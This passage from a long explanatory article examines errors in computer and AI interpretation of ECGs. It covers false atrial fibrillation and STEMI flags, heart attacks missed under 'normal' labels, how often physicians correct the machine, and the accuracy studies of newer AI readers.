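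The false diagnosis was also hard to remove later. In 43 of Bogun's patients, the final diagnosis was paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, which comes and goes. A normal ECG the following month wouldn't disprove this, because the patient could be between episodes. To remove the diagnosis, a doctor would have to find the original tracing and recognise that the machine had misread it.

### The same error in Swedish primary care

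Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, studied ECGs from 31 health centres in southern Sweden in the first half of 2016. A University of Glasgow program had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm in which the upper chambers beat rapidly but regularly, in 988 patients. Two experienced readers reviewed the ECGs, and a heart-rhythm specialist checked the suspected errors. The program was wrong about 89 patients (9%). Of its flutter diagnoses, 34% were false, compared with 7% of its fibrillation diagnoses.

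Records for 77 of the 89 patients contained a physician's interpretation. Physicians had accepted the false diagnosis in 36 of these cases (47%) and corrected it in 41. The 47% excludes the 12 patients with no recorded interpretation, because dividing by all 89, which gives 40%, would wrongly count them as corrected.

Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of the misdiagnosis. One was referred for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal rhythm, and ten went to an emergency department. Most of the 89 hadn't come about their heart rhythm. About half were attending a routine appointment, such as one for diabetes or high blood pressure, and only 3% had palpitations.

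None of the 12 patients on anticoagulants had a major bleed, and five of them later received a correct diagnosis. The absence of bleeds is only mildly reassuring. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year of treatment. At that rate, if all 12 had taken the drug for a year, we would expect about 0.3 to 0.5 bleeds in total and a 60% to 70% chance of none.

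### Why physicians left the errors in

Physicians in hospitals corrected more of these errors. *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which two cardiologists reread 10,279 hospital ECGs. According to Lindow and colleagues, the hospital's physicians had corrected 85% of the false readings, compared with 76% in Bogun's study and 53% in Sweden. The three studies used different software and covered different patients, but the gap is consistent with the idea that primary care physicians are less skilled with ECGs because they need some knowledge of almost every disease.

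Some of the Swedish errors were also hard to spot. In about half of them, extra heartbeats had made the rhythm irregular, and the P waves that ruled out fibrillation could be very small. Primary care physicians asked a cardiologist for help in nine cases, which led to a correct diagnosis in all nine. The physicians who asked presumably had doubts, so the result doesn't show how often a cardiologist would have corrected the other errors.

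In Sweden, physicians accepted 47% of the computer's false readings. This figure does not measure how much the computer's errors swayed them (the commission effect), because none of these studies measured how physicians would have read the same ECGs without the computer's diagnosis. In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, residents who had not seen the computer's wrong readings still agreed with about a third of them.

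Applying that 47% to STEMI flags would also be a mistake, because a patient with a false heart attack flag is usually in pain, and other doctors soon become involved. A cardiologist asked to open an artery will normally look at the ECG first. But the emergency physician has minutes to decide, while a doctor considering anticoagulants can usually wait for another opinion.

### What clinicians say about the software and what they do

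Most of the clinicians Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed said they didn't trust the current software. They called it "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had learned early in their careers to ignore it. A few used it, but mainly to check their own reading.

These statements seem hard to reconcile with Swedish physicians accepting nearly half of the false rhythm diagnoses. The two groups may differ. The interviews included eight emergency clinicians and five cardiologists but only three general practitioners, and the researchers recruited whoever was available. The researchers were also developing their own ECG software and showed participants examples of its output, which may have encouraged criticism of existing products. Participants also described their attitudes, which may not match what they do on a busy shift.

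Clinicians who distrust the software in general can also be unable to reject a particular flag. The junior doctor who couldn't find the STEMI had learned at medical school not to rely on automated readings, but that advice didn't give them the skill to be sure the ST segment was normal. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues found that less trained doctors worried about their own diagnoses because they didn't feel experienced enough to ignore the machine.

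*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analyzed 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai and found that physicians modified 31.3% of the machine's reports. This seems a more objective test because it recorded what physicians did to the text, but it counted any difference in wording as a modification and had no independent standard for the correct diagnosis. A physician might have replaced a false diagnosis of a heart attack or merely rephrased an accurate sentence.

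Two invented hospitals show why this matters. In each, the software reads 1,000 ECGs and makes an error in 200 of them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings that physicians correct | 180 | 60 |
| Wrong readings that physicians leave in | 20 | 140 |
| Correct readings that physicians reword | 130 | 250 |
| Correct readings that physicians leave unchanged | 670 | 550 |
| Modification rate | 31% | 31% |

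Both hospitals have the same software error rate and modification rate, but physicians in hospital B leave seven times as many errors in the record. In practice, physicians can also turn a correct reading into a wrong one, and the modification rate counts that like any other change. Bogun and Lindow avoided this problem by finding the machine's errors first and then checking what physicians had done with them.

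The 31.3% isn't a reliable estimate of how often physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed a report. The researchers excluded physicians who changed almost every report, such as those who changed more than 95%. They also sampled 10,000 ECGs from each of the eight busiest readers, who would otherwise have dominated the results. Those eight still supplied half of the ECGs analyzed.

The modification rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. By then the hospital was using newer versions of the software, which may have made fewer mistakes. Physicians may also have become more willing to accept its readings. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so a hospital that treated a falling rate as proof of better software could miss growing complacency.

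The results for individual diagnoses are more informative. Physicians deleted 39.4% of the machine's statements about ischaemia. Within that group, they deleted 44.6% of the statements that reported an anterior infarct. In total, they deleted 7,290 ischaemia statements and added 869. So physicians often overruled the machine about heart attacks, at least when they finalised the report.

This doesn't show that they caught most of the false ones. They left about 11,200 ischaemia statements in place, and nobody checked how many were wrong. Some statements also described infarcts that may have been years old, which a physician can delete without having to decide on urgent treatment. A correction in the final report may also come too late, because the emergency team may already have acted on the original.

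### What a false STEMI flag does to patients and staff

A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation can lead to years of unnecessary treatment, while most of the harm from a false STEMI flag comes in the first few hours. The flag may lead the hospital to call in its angiography team, and the 90-minute target leaves little time to question the diagnosis. Some hospitals could call the team automatically based on the machine's reading. A 2014 study by Min and colleagues, which Henderson (2014) appraised, tested whether that would speed up treatment.

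Angiography is fairly safe but carries some risks. The cardiologist passes a thin tube to the heart through an artery in the wrist or groin, which can cause bleeding or damage the artery. The dye can injure the kidneys, and in rare cases the procedure causes a stroke. Patients usually receive anti-clotting drugs beforehand. A patient who actually has pericarditis is exposed to these risks even though there is no blocked artery to reopen.

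An angiogram can be justified even if its result is normal. If the ECG closely resembles a STEMI and the pain persists, the procedure may be the only quick way to rule out a blocked artery. In Los Angeles, Bosson and colleagues judged some flags reasonable grounds for emergency angiography even though hospital records didn't support the flags. The 585 false positives are a clearer source of harm, if clinicians acted on them.

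Clot-dissolving drugs are more dangerous than angiography because they act throughout the body and can cause bleeding in the brain. Hospitals too far from an angiography centre use them instead, so a false STEMI flag could do the most damage there. An angiogram would show that the arteries were open, but a doctor who gives the drug has no such check beforehand. The danger is greatest if the pain comes from a tear in the aorta, which a doctor can mistake for a heart attack and which can bleed fatally. The studies of uncorrected readings covered only heart rhythm, so they can't show how many patients have received these drugs because of a false flag.

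False flags also affect staff and other patients. HSSIB reports that unnecessary activations of angiography teams add to costs and tire the teams. The whole Los Angeles ambulance system had 585 false flags in a year, or about 11 a week, although an ambulance crew or physician could overrule a flag before anyone called the team. If a team comes in for a patient with open arteries, a patient with a real STEMI may have to wait.

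Repeated false alarms can also make clinicians ignore a true one. HSSIB describes an ambulance crew who visited an 85-year-old woman with nausea and vomiting but no chest pain. The monitor reported an abnormal finding on her ECG, although it had analysed the tracing as that of a man over 40. The crew had seen inaccurate readings before, when a patient moved or something else interfered with the recording, and they didn't believe this one. They left her at home, and she died of a heart attack that afternoon.

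## Not examining the ST segment when nothing is flagged

A false flag at least gives a clinician a statement to check against the tracing. When the software misses an ST elevation, the heading is "normal" or something vague, and nothing on the page points to the leads that matter. McLaren's *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG* describes a 50-year-old who came to triage after an hour of chest pain. The software labelled the ECG "normal", and the first troponin was 6 ng/L, well under the upper limit of 26. An emergency physician saw the tracing straight away, recognised swollen T waves in leads I and aVL, and had the angiography team called in. The angiogram showed a 99% blockage in a branch of the left anterior descending artery, and the next troponin was 4,000. If the department had relied on the label, the patient could have been left in the waiting room, because the first troponin was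 also normal.

### How silence turns into delay

A physician who sees "normal ECG" may glance at the tracing, sign it and return to another patient. Nobody has much reason to look at it again until the pain worsens or a blood test comes back abnormal. A triage nurse may also use the label to decide who gets the next bed, so a patient with a "normal" ECG waits behind others. Under some protocols, no physician sees the tracing until the patient's turn comes, which could take minutes, or hours if the department is crowded.

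A vaguer label can cause the same delay if the reader assumes that the absence of the word "STEMI" rules one out. Kusterbeck's *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* quotes Stephen Smith, the emergency physician behind Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, who considers tracings labelled "nonspecific" just as important as those labelled "normal". He estimates that about 30% of patients with a non-STEMI heart attack have an acutely blocked artery.

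The software is most likely to flag nothing when readers need help. HSSIB found that one ambulance program's sensitivity fell to 37–47% for borderline STEMIs, in which the ST segment is abnormal but below the thresholds. Missing patient details can also prevent a flag. On some monitors, crews can press a button to skip entering age and sex, and the software then assumes the patient is a man of 45 or 50.

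### Why the error leaves little trace

Researchers can find false flags by rereading the tracings that the software flagged, as Bogun and colleagues did with atrial fibrillation. To find missed ST elevations, they would have to reread thousands of tracings labelled "normal", nearly all of which are labelled correctly. The record doesn't show how long anyone looked at the ST segment, and if a cardiologist later agrees with the software, it contains no disagreement to suggest a miss.

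The final diagnosis can hide the miss too. Powerful Medical's *Door-to-balloon Time Outperforms St-segment Elevation* (2025) summarises a two-centre registry study in which time to treatment predicted a final diagnosis of STEMI better than ST elevation did. The company sells AI software for reading ECGs, so it has an interest in the result. McLaren's 50-year-old fits the pattern, though. This patient was treated quickly and left hospital with a diagnosis of STEMI, even though a cardiologist judged that none of the ECGs met the criteria. A similar patient treated a day later would probably have been recorded as a non-STEMI and so left out of an audit of STEMI care.

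Incident reports don't supply the missing data. HSSIB thinks staff probably report only incidents that lead directly to harm, and manufacturers told its investigators that they receive few incident investigations. If a patient survives with a weakened heart after a four-hour delay, staff may never file a report about the ECG software.

### Heart attacks with a "normal" first ECG

Researchers can avoid rereading thousands of normal tracings by starting with patients whose angiograms showed the blockage. In *Four patients with chest pain and ‘normal’ ECG*, McLaren summarises a review of this kind he did with colleagues. They examined every "Code STEMI", an emergency call for the angiography team, at two urban academic emergency departments from 2016 to 2022.

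The calls led to 536 angiograms, which showed a culprit lesion (the narrowing or blockage responsible for the heart attack) that needed treatment in 394 patients. The software had labelled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 16 of these patients (4.1%). With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 6.5%. The software had also labelled the first ECG "normal" in two other patients in the series, who had no culprit lesion.

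Emergency physicians recognised the heart attack in real time in 6 of the 16 patients (37.5%). Those six reached the catheterisation laboratory a mean of 80.2 minutes after arrival, compared with 237.7 minutes for the other ten. In ten of the 16 patients, no ECG had a machine reading of STEMI, and physicians called the team because of other ECG changes, poor movement of the heart wall on ultrasound, or pain that treatment didn't relieve.

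McLaren gives details of four of the patients:

| Patient | Cardiologist's reading | Recognised at once | Angiogram | Door-to-cath time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | No | Left anterior descending artery, 100% blocked | 145 minutes |
| 2 | Otherwise normal | Yes | Branch of the circumflex, 99% blocked | 95 minutes |
| 3 | Inferior injury | Yes | Right coronary artery, 100% blocked | 52 minutes |
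| 4 | STEMI, from extra leads on the back | Yes | Ramus intermedius, 100% blocked | 91 minutes |

The first patient had a repeat ECG after an hour, which both the software and the cardiologist also read as normal. The team acted only when the pain continued and the first troponin came back at 611. Troponin later exceeded 50,000, which indicates a very large heart attack.

### What the review leaves open

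The 4.1% covers only patients for whom someone eventually called a Code STEMI. McLaren expects the true share to be higher, because patients admitted as non-STEMI are more likely to have subtle ECG changes that the software misses. Suppose, for example, that the same departments had treated another 200 patients with occlusions as non-STEMI, and that 40 of them had a "normal" first ECG. The share would rise from 16 in 394 to 56 in 594, or 9.4%. Patients treated as non-STEMI probably also waited longer, since the guideline allows up to 24 hours for many of them.

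The gap of 157.5 minutes doesn't measure the harm of the label either, because all 16 patients had a "normal" ECG. It compares heart attacks that physicians recognised with ones they didn't, and recognised heart attacks are naturally treated faster. The six recognised patients may also have had clearer ECG changes or more severe pain, and in some of the other ten the artery may not have closed fully until after the first ECG.

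The review has no comparison with unlabelled tracings, so it can't show whether physicians missed the ten because they looked less carefully. That explanation is hard to support for the first patient in the table, because the cardiologist also read the ECG as normal. With only ten patients, one very long wait could also raise the mean considerably.

The delays matter whatever caused them. If the guideline's 7.5% increase in relative risk for every 30 minutes held for the whole delay, a delay of 157.5 minutes would raise a 10% risk of death within a year to about 14%. This estimate is rough because the 7.5% comes from patients with recognised STEMIs, and someone whose artery keeps reopening may lose less heart muscle over the same period.

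### When physicians replaced triage nurses as first readers

Mawri, Michaels and colleagues (2016), in *The Comparison of Physician to Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms on ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction*, studied what happened when a hospital changed who read the ECG first. Until June 2006 a triage nurse reviewed the first ECG, and from July 2006 an emergency physician read it within ten minutes. The study included 340 consecutive patients with confirmed STEMI who had emergency procedures between September 2003 and December 2009. The software had failed to identify a heart attack in 102 of them (30%).

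| | Triage nurse, 173 patients | Emergency physician, 167 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to call the team | 19 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Median door-to-balloon time | 113 minutes | 85 minutes |

Door-to-balloon time, measured from the patient's arrival until the cardiologist opens the artery, fell by 28 minutes, but the time to call the team fell by only three. Earlier recognition would most directly shorten the time to the call, so most of the improvement probably had other causes. The team may have started arriving sooner, or the laboratory may have become quicker to prepare. American hospitals were also trying to shorten these times in the same years, and a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of that effort from the effect of the change of reader.

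The published abstract also doesn't compare the improvement in the 102 patients whose STEMIs the software missed with that in the other 238. If physicians were compensating for the missing flags, the 102 should have improved the most. Mawri and colleagues show that the software often failed to flag confirmed STEMIs, but their 28-minute figure is weak evidence of how much delay those misses caused. The programs have probably also changed since 2009.

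### What coroners and safety investigators have found

In official investigations of missed heart attacks, the software has usually reported an abnormality. HSSIB reviewed nine investigations by English ambulance services into missed STEMIs. The software had reported "STEMI" in one and some other abnormality in the remaining eight. HSSIB also heard of other cases in which the software had labelled an abnormal ECG as normal.

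*Lauren Smith* (Lees, 2023) is the coroner's report on the death of the 29-year-old woman whose crew rejected a heart attack reading. The coroner found a gross failure to interpret the ECG correctly. Both crew members testified that they had not recognised the ST elevation and had never heard of pathological Q waves, which are deep downward deflections that can indicate dead heart muscle. Neither seemed to have noticed or acted on the monitor's reading. Lack of skill explains this miss better than reliance on the software, which was right.

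*Prabhabai Cangi* (Walker, 2026) describes a 78-year-old Londoner who had intermittent burning chest pain over three days. In August 2025 an ambulance crew recorded an abnormal ECG with some ST elevation but left her at home to see her own doctor. She later died in hospital after a heart attack. The coroner concluded that she would probably have survived longer if the crew had taken her to hospital. He criticised the lack of a clear way for crews to get a specialist's opinion when they planned to leave a patient at home despite an abnormal automated reading.

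A case without ST elevation comes closer to the error of omission. Morris (2024), in *Thomas Gibson*, describes a 40-year-old who went to hospital with a stomach illness. The computer reported long QT syndrome, a disorder of the heart's electrical recovery, and a junior doctor treated him for it. But he had complete heart block, in which signals from the heart's upper chambers don't reach the lower ones. The computer also misread a second ECG, and three doctors failed to recognise the block. He died at home 11 days later. The coroner criticised the hospital for concentrating on the three doctors' mistakes instead of the conditions in which they made them. But the computer labelled both ECGs abnormal, and Morris does not conclude that its readings misled the doctors.

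So none of these findings shows that a "normal" label led to a death from a missed STEMI. Such deaths may be rare, but they are also harder for an inquest to attribute to the software. If a crew ignores a correct flag, the contradiction is on the printout, but if a physician agrees with a false "normal", the coroner sees a doctor who misread an ECG, and the software's part may never come up. Stephen Smith told Kusterbeck that missed occlusions may bring significant legal liability in future, but he cited no judgment.

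### The argument for letting "normal" tracings wait

Several research groups, including Deutsch and colleagues, have argued that a physician need not look at a "normal" triage ECG immediately. They say that screening every ECG constantly interrupts physicians, and that interruptions cause mistakes. In their view, few patients would be at risk because the "normal" label is almost always right, and someone would soon notice the rare missed heart attack.

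Interruptions are common, but postponing the "normal" tracings would remove only a few of them. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* (Soares, Price and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which emergency physicians were interrupted 5 to 15 times an hour. The invented department used earlier to explain NPV records 10,000 triage ECGs, 2,500 of them labelled "normal". If that is a year's work, the policy would prevent about seven interruptions a day. One physician's post, staffed around the clock, would have 120 to 360 a day, so the policy would remove at most 6% of them, and less if several physicians were on duty.

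### Whether the interruptions cause errors

Soares and colleagues asked 35 emergency physicians, from interns to senior staff, to watch videos that simulated a medical student presenting complicated patients. Every minute, the video paused and the physician had 15 seconds to judge an ECG, a chest X-ray or a laboratory result from an unknown patient in triage. Afterwards, the physicians watched other videos without interruption and judged a second set of results with no time limit. Each set included 13 ECGs, five of which showed a STEMI.

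The physicians interpreted 89% of the ECGs correctly when the ECGs interrupted them and 91% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). They detected 82% of STEMIs with interruptions and 81% without. Specificity was 90% with interruptions and 97% without, so interruptions may have caused some false alarms, but this difference was also uncertain (P = 0.07).

The trial was large enough to detect a drop in accuracy of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison, because everyone did the interrupted part first.

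This study tested whether an interruption makes physicians misread the ECG, but those who want fewer interruptions also worry about the patient the physician was already treating. The physicians took a memory test on the patients in the videos, but the published results don't show whether their scores were worse after interruptions. Soares and colleagues cite observational studies that link interruptions to errors in ordering and dispensing drugs, along with experiments in drug ordering, surgery and clinical decisions that found no such link. Showing an ECG to a busy physician could plausibly harm another patient, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

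In the simulation, interruptions made physicians less accurate when they had little confidence in their interpretation. A faint ST elevation that the software has labelled "normal" is the kind of tracing that would leave a physician unsure. Immediate review may therefore work least well on these ECGs, which most need it.

### Whether the label is almost always right

The triage studies support this claim, but they included few heart attacks. According to a 2019 editorial quoted on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, one hospital identified about 60 occlusions with clear ST elevation in a typical year. A 16-week study there would include about 18 of them, and even a mediocre program would be unlikely to call many of those ECGs normal. A better test of the "normal" label is how often it misses subtle occlusions, which most triage studies weren't designed to find.

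*Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?* (Clay Smith, 2022) describes a larger study by Winter and colleagues, which covered 989 patients with computer-normal ECGs. The cardiologist's reading differed in a clinically significant way in 60 of them (6.1%), but none needed emergency catheterisation within four hours of arrival. However, McLaren's unrecognised patients took a mean of 237.7 minutes, almost exactly four hours. Some of them probably took longer, and Winter's study wouldn't have counted them as misses if their delays had pushed the procedure past the four-hour limit.

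The choice of standard caused a similar difficulty in a one-year Canadian study by Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues, which McLaren criticises. The researchers judged the "normal" label against a cardiologist's interpretation and concluded that immediate physician review doesn't change the care of patients with "normal" ECGs. One patient, a 68-year-old woman, had a final diagnosis of STEMI. The emergency physician had noticed ST elevation in several leads but thought its shape was harmless, and the team arranged emergency catheterisation only after her troponin tests came back positive. The researchers called her diagnosis contentious because the first ECG didn't meet the STEMI criteria and the cardiologist had read it as normal.

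McLaren argues that the patient's outcome should be the standard, and he is right when the question is whether postponing review is safe. A patient with a blocked artery needs treatment whether or not a cardiologist can see the blockage on the ECG. But the woman's case also supports the researchers' narrower point, because a physician looked at her ECG and described the elevation, and this didn't speed up her treatment.

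The label's reliability also depends on the program. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog reports that the Veritas program labelled 364 of 1,473 emergency department ECGs "normal", and that five of those 364 (1.4%) were missed emergencies. The comparison was meant to show the advantages of a newer AI program, and "emergency" may cover more than heart attacks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the NPVs for Marquette 12SL. Even so, a hospital that uses another program can't assume that the Marquette results apply.

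### How soon someone would catch a miss

Postponing review is safest if another check soon reveals the heart attack. The most obvious checks are the physician's examination, a blood test and a repeat ECG.

A "normal" ECG can lower the patient's priority, so the examination may come late. Troponin takes time to rise, and Stephen Smith says the first test is negative in a quarter of patients even when the STEMI is obvious. The 50-year-old who came to triage after an hour of pain had a normal first troponin result, so staff would have had to wait for the second.

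A repeat ECG may carry the same label as the first. Walsh, in *Trust a computer read of “Normal ECG” at your peril!*, describes an older patient whose chest discomfort had lasted an hour. The software labeled the first ECG normal, and labeled a second one normal about 15 minutes later, when the discomfort had almost gone. The second ECG still showed slight ST elevation, and the angiogram showed no flow through the middle of the left anterior descending artery.

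*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025) describes 42 patients with proven occlusions and at least one ECG that a conventional program had called normal. The patients had 96 ECGs before treatment, an average of 2.3 each, but the conventional software identified an acute heart attack in only eight patients. It labelled four tracings "normal" that met the STEMI criteria. Most of the cases came from Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, and Smith had recognised the occlusion on the ECG in every one, so the cases can't show how often the software misses occlusions. They do show that a department can't count on the software to correct its mistake on the next tracing.

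McLaren's review has the only figures here on how long a miss can last. The mean for ten patients was 237.7 minutes, nearly twice the guideline's two-hour limit for angiography when a patient without STEMI has persistent pain or is unstable. Those ten were only the patients whose physicians did eventually call the angiography team, so it seems optimistic to say that a miss will be caught "soon."

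### What defenders can reply

People who favour postponing review can point out that McLaren and colleagues found only 16 such patients in seven years at two departments, or slightly more than one per department per year. Physicians recognised six of them in real time, and immediate review can't help a patient if the physician misses the heart attack on the ECG.

In the invented department, two of the 2,500 "normal" tracings came from patients with an occlusion. If physicians recognised 37.5% of such cases, immediate review would interrupt them roughly 3,300 times for each occlusion they recognised early. It wouldn't add to the reading, because someone would have to read the tracings later anyway. For each occlusion recognised early, one patient might receive treatment two or three hours sooner, if the whole difference in McLaren's review were due to recognition.

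Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm the interruptions do. If one interruption in 10,000 seriously harmed another patient, the 3,300 interruptions would cause about a third of a case of serious harm on average. At one in 1,000, they would cause more than three cases, and the policy would be hard to defend. There was no sign of harm on that scale in the simulation, but it didn't measure harm to other patients.

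Critics of postponement would reduce the burden in other ways. Clay Smith would rather cut unnecessary pop-ups from electronic records than stop showing physicians ECGs. Ken Grauer, commenting on McLaren's four patients, wrote that he could see in less than five seconds per ECG that the patient needed urgent angiography, and that others can learn to do the same. But Grauer is an expert, and he was reading ECGs for a blog post about heart attacks that software had missed. A physician on an ordinary shift would see hundreds of harmless "normal" tracings for each one like these.

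The evidence favours immediate review for patients with chest pain or other symptoms of a heart attack. The benefit to a patient with an occlusion is large and reasonably well documented, whereas the harm from a few extra interruptions a day is still mostly assumed. The case is weaker for routine ECGs. Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, advises that "normal ECG" is the software's most reliable statement, and for a healthy person with occasional extra beats, a short wait for the over-read would rarely matter.

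### What current guidance requires

As Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge, the ten-minute limit in American guidance covers every ECG recorded for an adult with chest pain, including those the machine reads as "normal". Their proposal would therefore require changing the recommendation or deciding locally to depart from it. According to 2022 guidance from the American College of Cardiology, quoted by Kusterbeck, the STEMI criteria alone miss a significant minority of acute occlusions. The guidance recommends that clinicians examine the ECG closely for subtle signs, which they can't do by reading only the heading.

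HSSIB cites 2019 guidance for British ambulance crews from the Joint Royal Colleges Ambulance Liaison Committee. The guidance describes automated interpretation as a useful tool but forbids crews to rule out an acute coronary syndrome on the basis of a normal ECG alone, and tells them to repeat the recording. The manufacturers take a similar position, and one writes in its device's instructions that the automated reading is no substitute for a trained clinician's judgment. British hospitals have less guidance. After Thomas Gibson's death, Morris wrote to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets clinical guidelines in England, raising the concern that no authoritative national guideline covered the use and interpretation of ECGs across clinical settings.

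## Whether more accurate AI readers reduce the danger

Newer AI programs detect more blocked arteries than rule-based ones, and in a randomised trial one of them shortened the wait for treatment. They still miss many, including almost half in the largest study of emergency patients. A clinician who trusts a better program may also check less when it flags nothing. No published ECG study appears to have measured how often clinicians catch what an AI reader misses.

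### How a network trained on angiograms reads an ECG

Developers train a neural network on thousands of example tracings, each with a correct answer, instead of writing thresholds for the ST segment. The training procedure works out how to get from the tracing to the answer. For Queen of Hearts, a program from the Slovak company Powerful Medical, the correct answers came from angiograms. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 ECGs were used to develop the program.

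*From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a review of AI in heart attack care, describes one version of the network with about 210,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The network takes in the raw voltages of all twelve leads, so it doesn't need a separate step to mark the J point. Its early layers slide small filters along the tracing, each responding to a shape such as a steep slope or a broad hump. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the last layers convert these into a score from 0 to 1.

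During training, the network scores a tracing and the procedure compares the score with the angiogram. A common way to measure the error, where *p* is the score, is:

Error = −ln(*p*) if the artery was blocked, or −ln(1 − *p*) if it was open

For a blocked artery, a score of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes count most. The procedure then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. If tracings with de Winter T waves usually came from patients with blocked arteries, the network can learn to give them high scores without anyone writing a rule for that pattern.

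Training therefore pushes the network to detect the occlusion itself rather than ST elevation, which is a proxy for it. But the angiogram is an imperfect reference, because an artery can reopen between the ECG and the procedure.

According to the review, the network had an area under the curve of 0.938 in the developers' test on 2,222 patients, compared with 0.843 for ECG specialists and 0.651 for the STEMI criteria. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen tracing from a patient with an occlusion scores higher than a randomly chosen tracing from a patient without one.

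The network still applies a threshold, but to its score. Lindow and colleagues give two examples, using a cut-off of 0.5. A 68-year-old woman with an occlusion had an ECG that didn't meet the STEMI criteria. The older Glasgow program attributed it to early repolarisation, but Queen of Hearts scored it 0.93. A 62-year-old man with an occlusion had an ECG that did meet the criteria. The Glasgow program flagged a possible acute infarct, but Queen of Hearts scored the ECG 0.49, a negative result. A physician who had replaced the Glasgow program with Queen of Hearts would have had no flag for this man's ST elevation.

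### The American registry

The best-known test of Queen of Hearts is *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations*, a registry study by Herman, Mumma and colleagues published online in October 2025 and in print in January 2026. Between January 2020 and May 2024, three hospitals in Boston, Sacramento and Houston called in the angiography team for 1,032 patients with suspected STEMI. Angiograms and blood tests confirmed a heart attack in 601 of them. The researchers then ran the AI on each patient's first ECG.

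| | AI | Standard triage |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks detected, of 601 | 553 (92.0%) | 427 (71.0%) |
| False positives, of 431 | 34 (7.9%) | 180 (41.8%) |

The false-positive figures are hard to interpret. The hospitals had called the team for all 431 patients without a confirmed heart attack, so the 180 must be a narrower count, perhaps based on how staff read the first ECG. The paper gives specificities of 81.0% for the AI and 29.0% for standard triage, but false-positive rates of 7.9% and 41.8% would mean specificities of 92.1% and 58.2%. Its specificities are based on 531 patients, 100 more than the number without a heart attack. The AI did better on either set of figures, but how much better is uncertain.

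The study was also retrospective, so no clinician saw the AI's answer or acted on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* points out that the gains come from a model of what would have happened. If the hospitals had called the team only when the AI flagged the first ECG, they would have avoided 397 false calls. But 48 patients with heart attacks would have depended on a clinician to overrule the AI or on a later ECG.

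The registry included only patients who had already worried someone enough to call the team. The study therefore leaves out occlusions that nobody noticed, which an AI reader would most need to find. It also leaves out the thousands of harmless tracings on which the AI might have raised a false alarm. In an editorial quoted by CRTonline (2025), the cardiologist Mohamad Alkhouli urged caution because the developers had built the model to find blocked arteries rather than STEMI.

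Robert Herman, the study's lead author, is Powerful Medical's co-founder and chief medical officer, and two other authors, Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, hold shares in the company. The AI analysis was blinded, which limits the room for bias in the readings but not in the choice of patients or comparisons.

A smaller study of an AI model at one academic hospital found a similar sensitivity but more false alarms. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2025) covers 304 activations, of which 118 were false. The AI correctly rejected 86 of the false activations but would have accepted the other 32 (27%). Its sensitivity was 89.2%, compared with 68.3% for the STEMI criteria.

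### Chest pain patients in Swedish emergency departments

Lindow and colleagues tested Queen of Hearts on a less selected group of 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain in 2017 and 2018. Ambulance crews had already taken patients with an obvious STEMI straight to the angiography laboratory or the cardiac ward, so the 467 occlusions that remained were harder to recognise.

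| Method | Occlusions found | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 243 | 52% | 51% |
| STEMI criteria with extra leads and rules | about 190 | 41% | 14% |
| Glasgow program's printed statement | about 150 | 32% | 26% |
| STEMI criteria | 107 | 23% | 17% |

Queen of Hearts found the most occlusions and raised the fewest false alarms. Of its 237 false alarms, 133 were for patients who were having a heart attack without an occlusion. Counting these, more than three-quarters of the people it flagged had a heart attack of some kind. Smith, Meyers and Herman also co-wrote this study. The researchers settled the diagnoses before anyone ran the software, and the company ran it without knowing the diagnoses.

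The AI missed the other 224 occlusions. At a lower cut-off of 0.05, it would detect 57 of these but still miss 167, and it would raise 581 more false flags, about ten for each extra occlusion detected.

The program's sensitivity depends on whose ECGs it reads. It was 92% in the American registry and 81% in the developers' test, where the cut-off was also lower. Andrade and colleagues found a sensitivity of only 58.9% in a Portuguese group, in *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026). A hospital that relies on the registry figure and expects the program to miss 8% of heart attacks could find that it misses far more among its own patients.

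### What the Bolzano figures measure

The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced in March that an AI reader had outperformed standard pathways at detecting occlusions. The study, at the Central Hospital in Bolzano, Italy, included 1,490 patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome but no ST elevation on the first ECG. A STEMI rule that measured those first ECGs correctly would flag none of these patients.

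According to NDTV, which published the figures, the AI correctly identified the heart attack in 84% of cases and clinicians reading the ECG did so in 42%. These look like sensitivities, but the published counts give a different picture:

| | Occlusion | No occlusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag | 91 | 17 | 108 |
| No AI flag | 27 | 1,355 | 1,382 |
| Total | 118 | 1,372 | 1,490 |

The AI's sensitivity was 91 of 118, or 77%, as the same article reports. The 84% is 91 of 108, its PPV.

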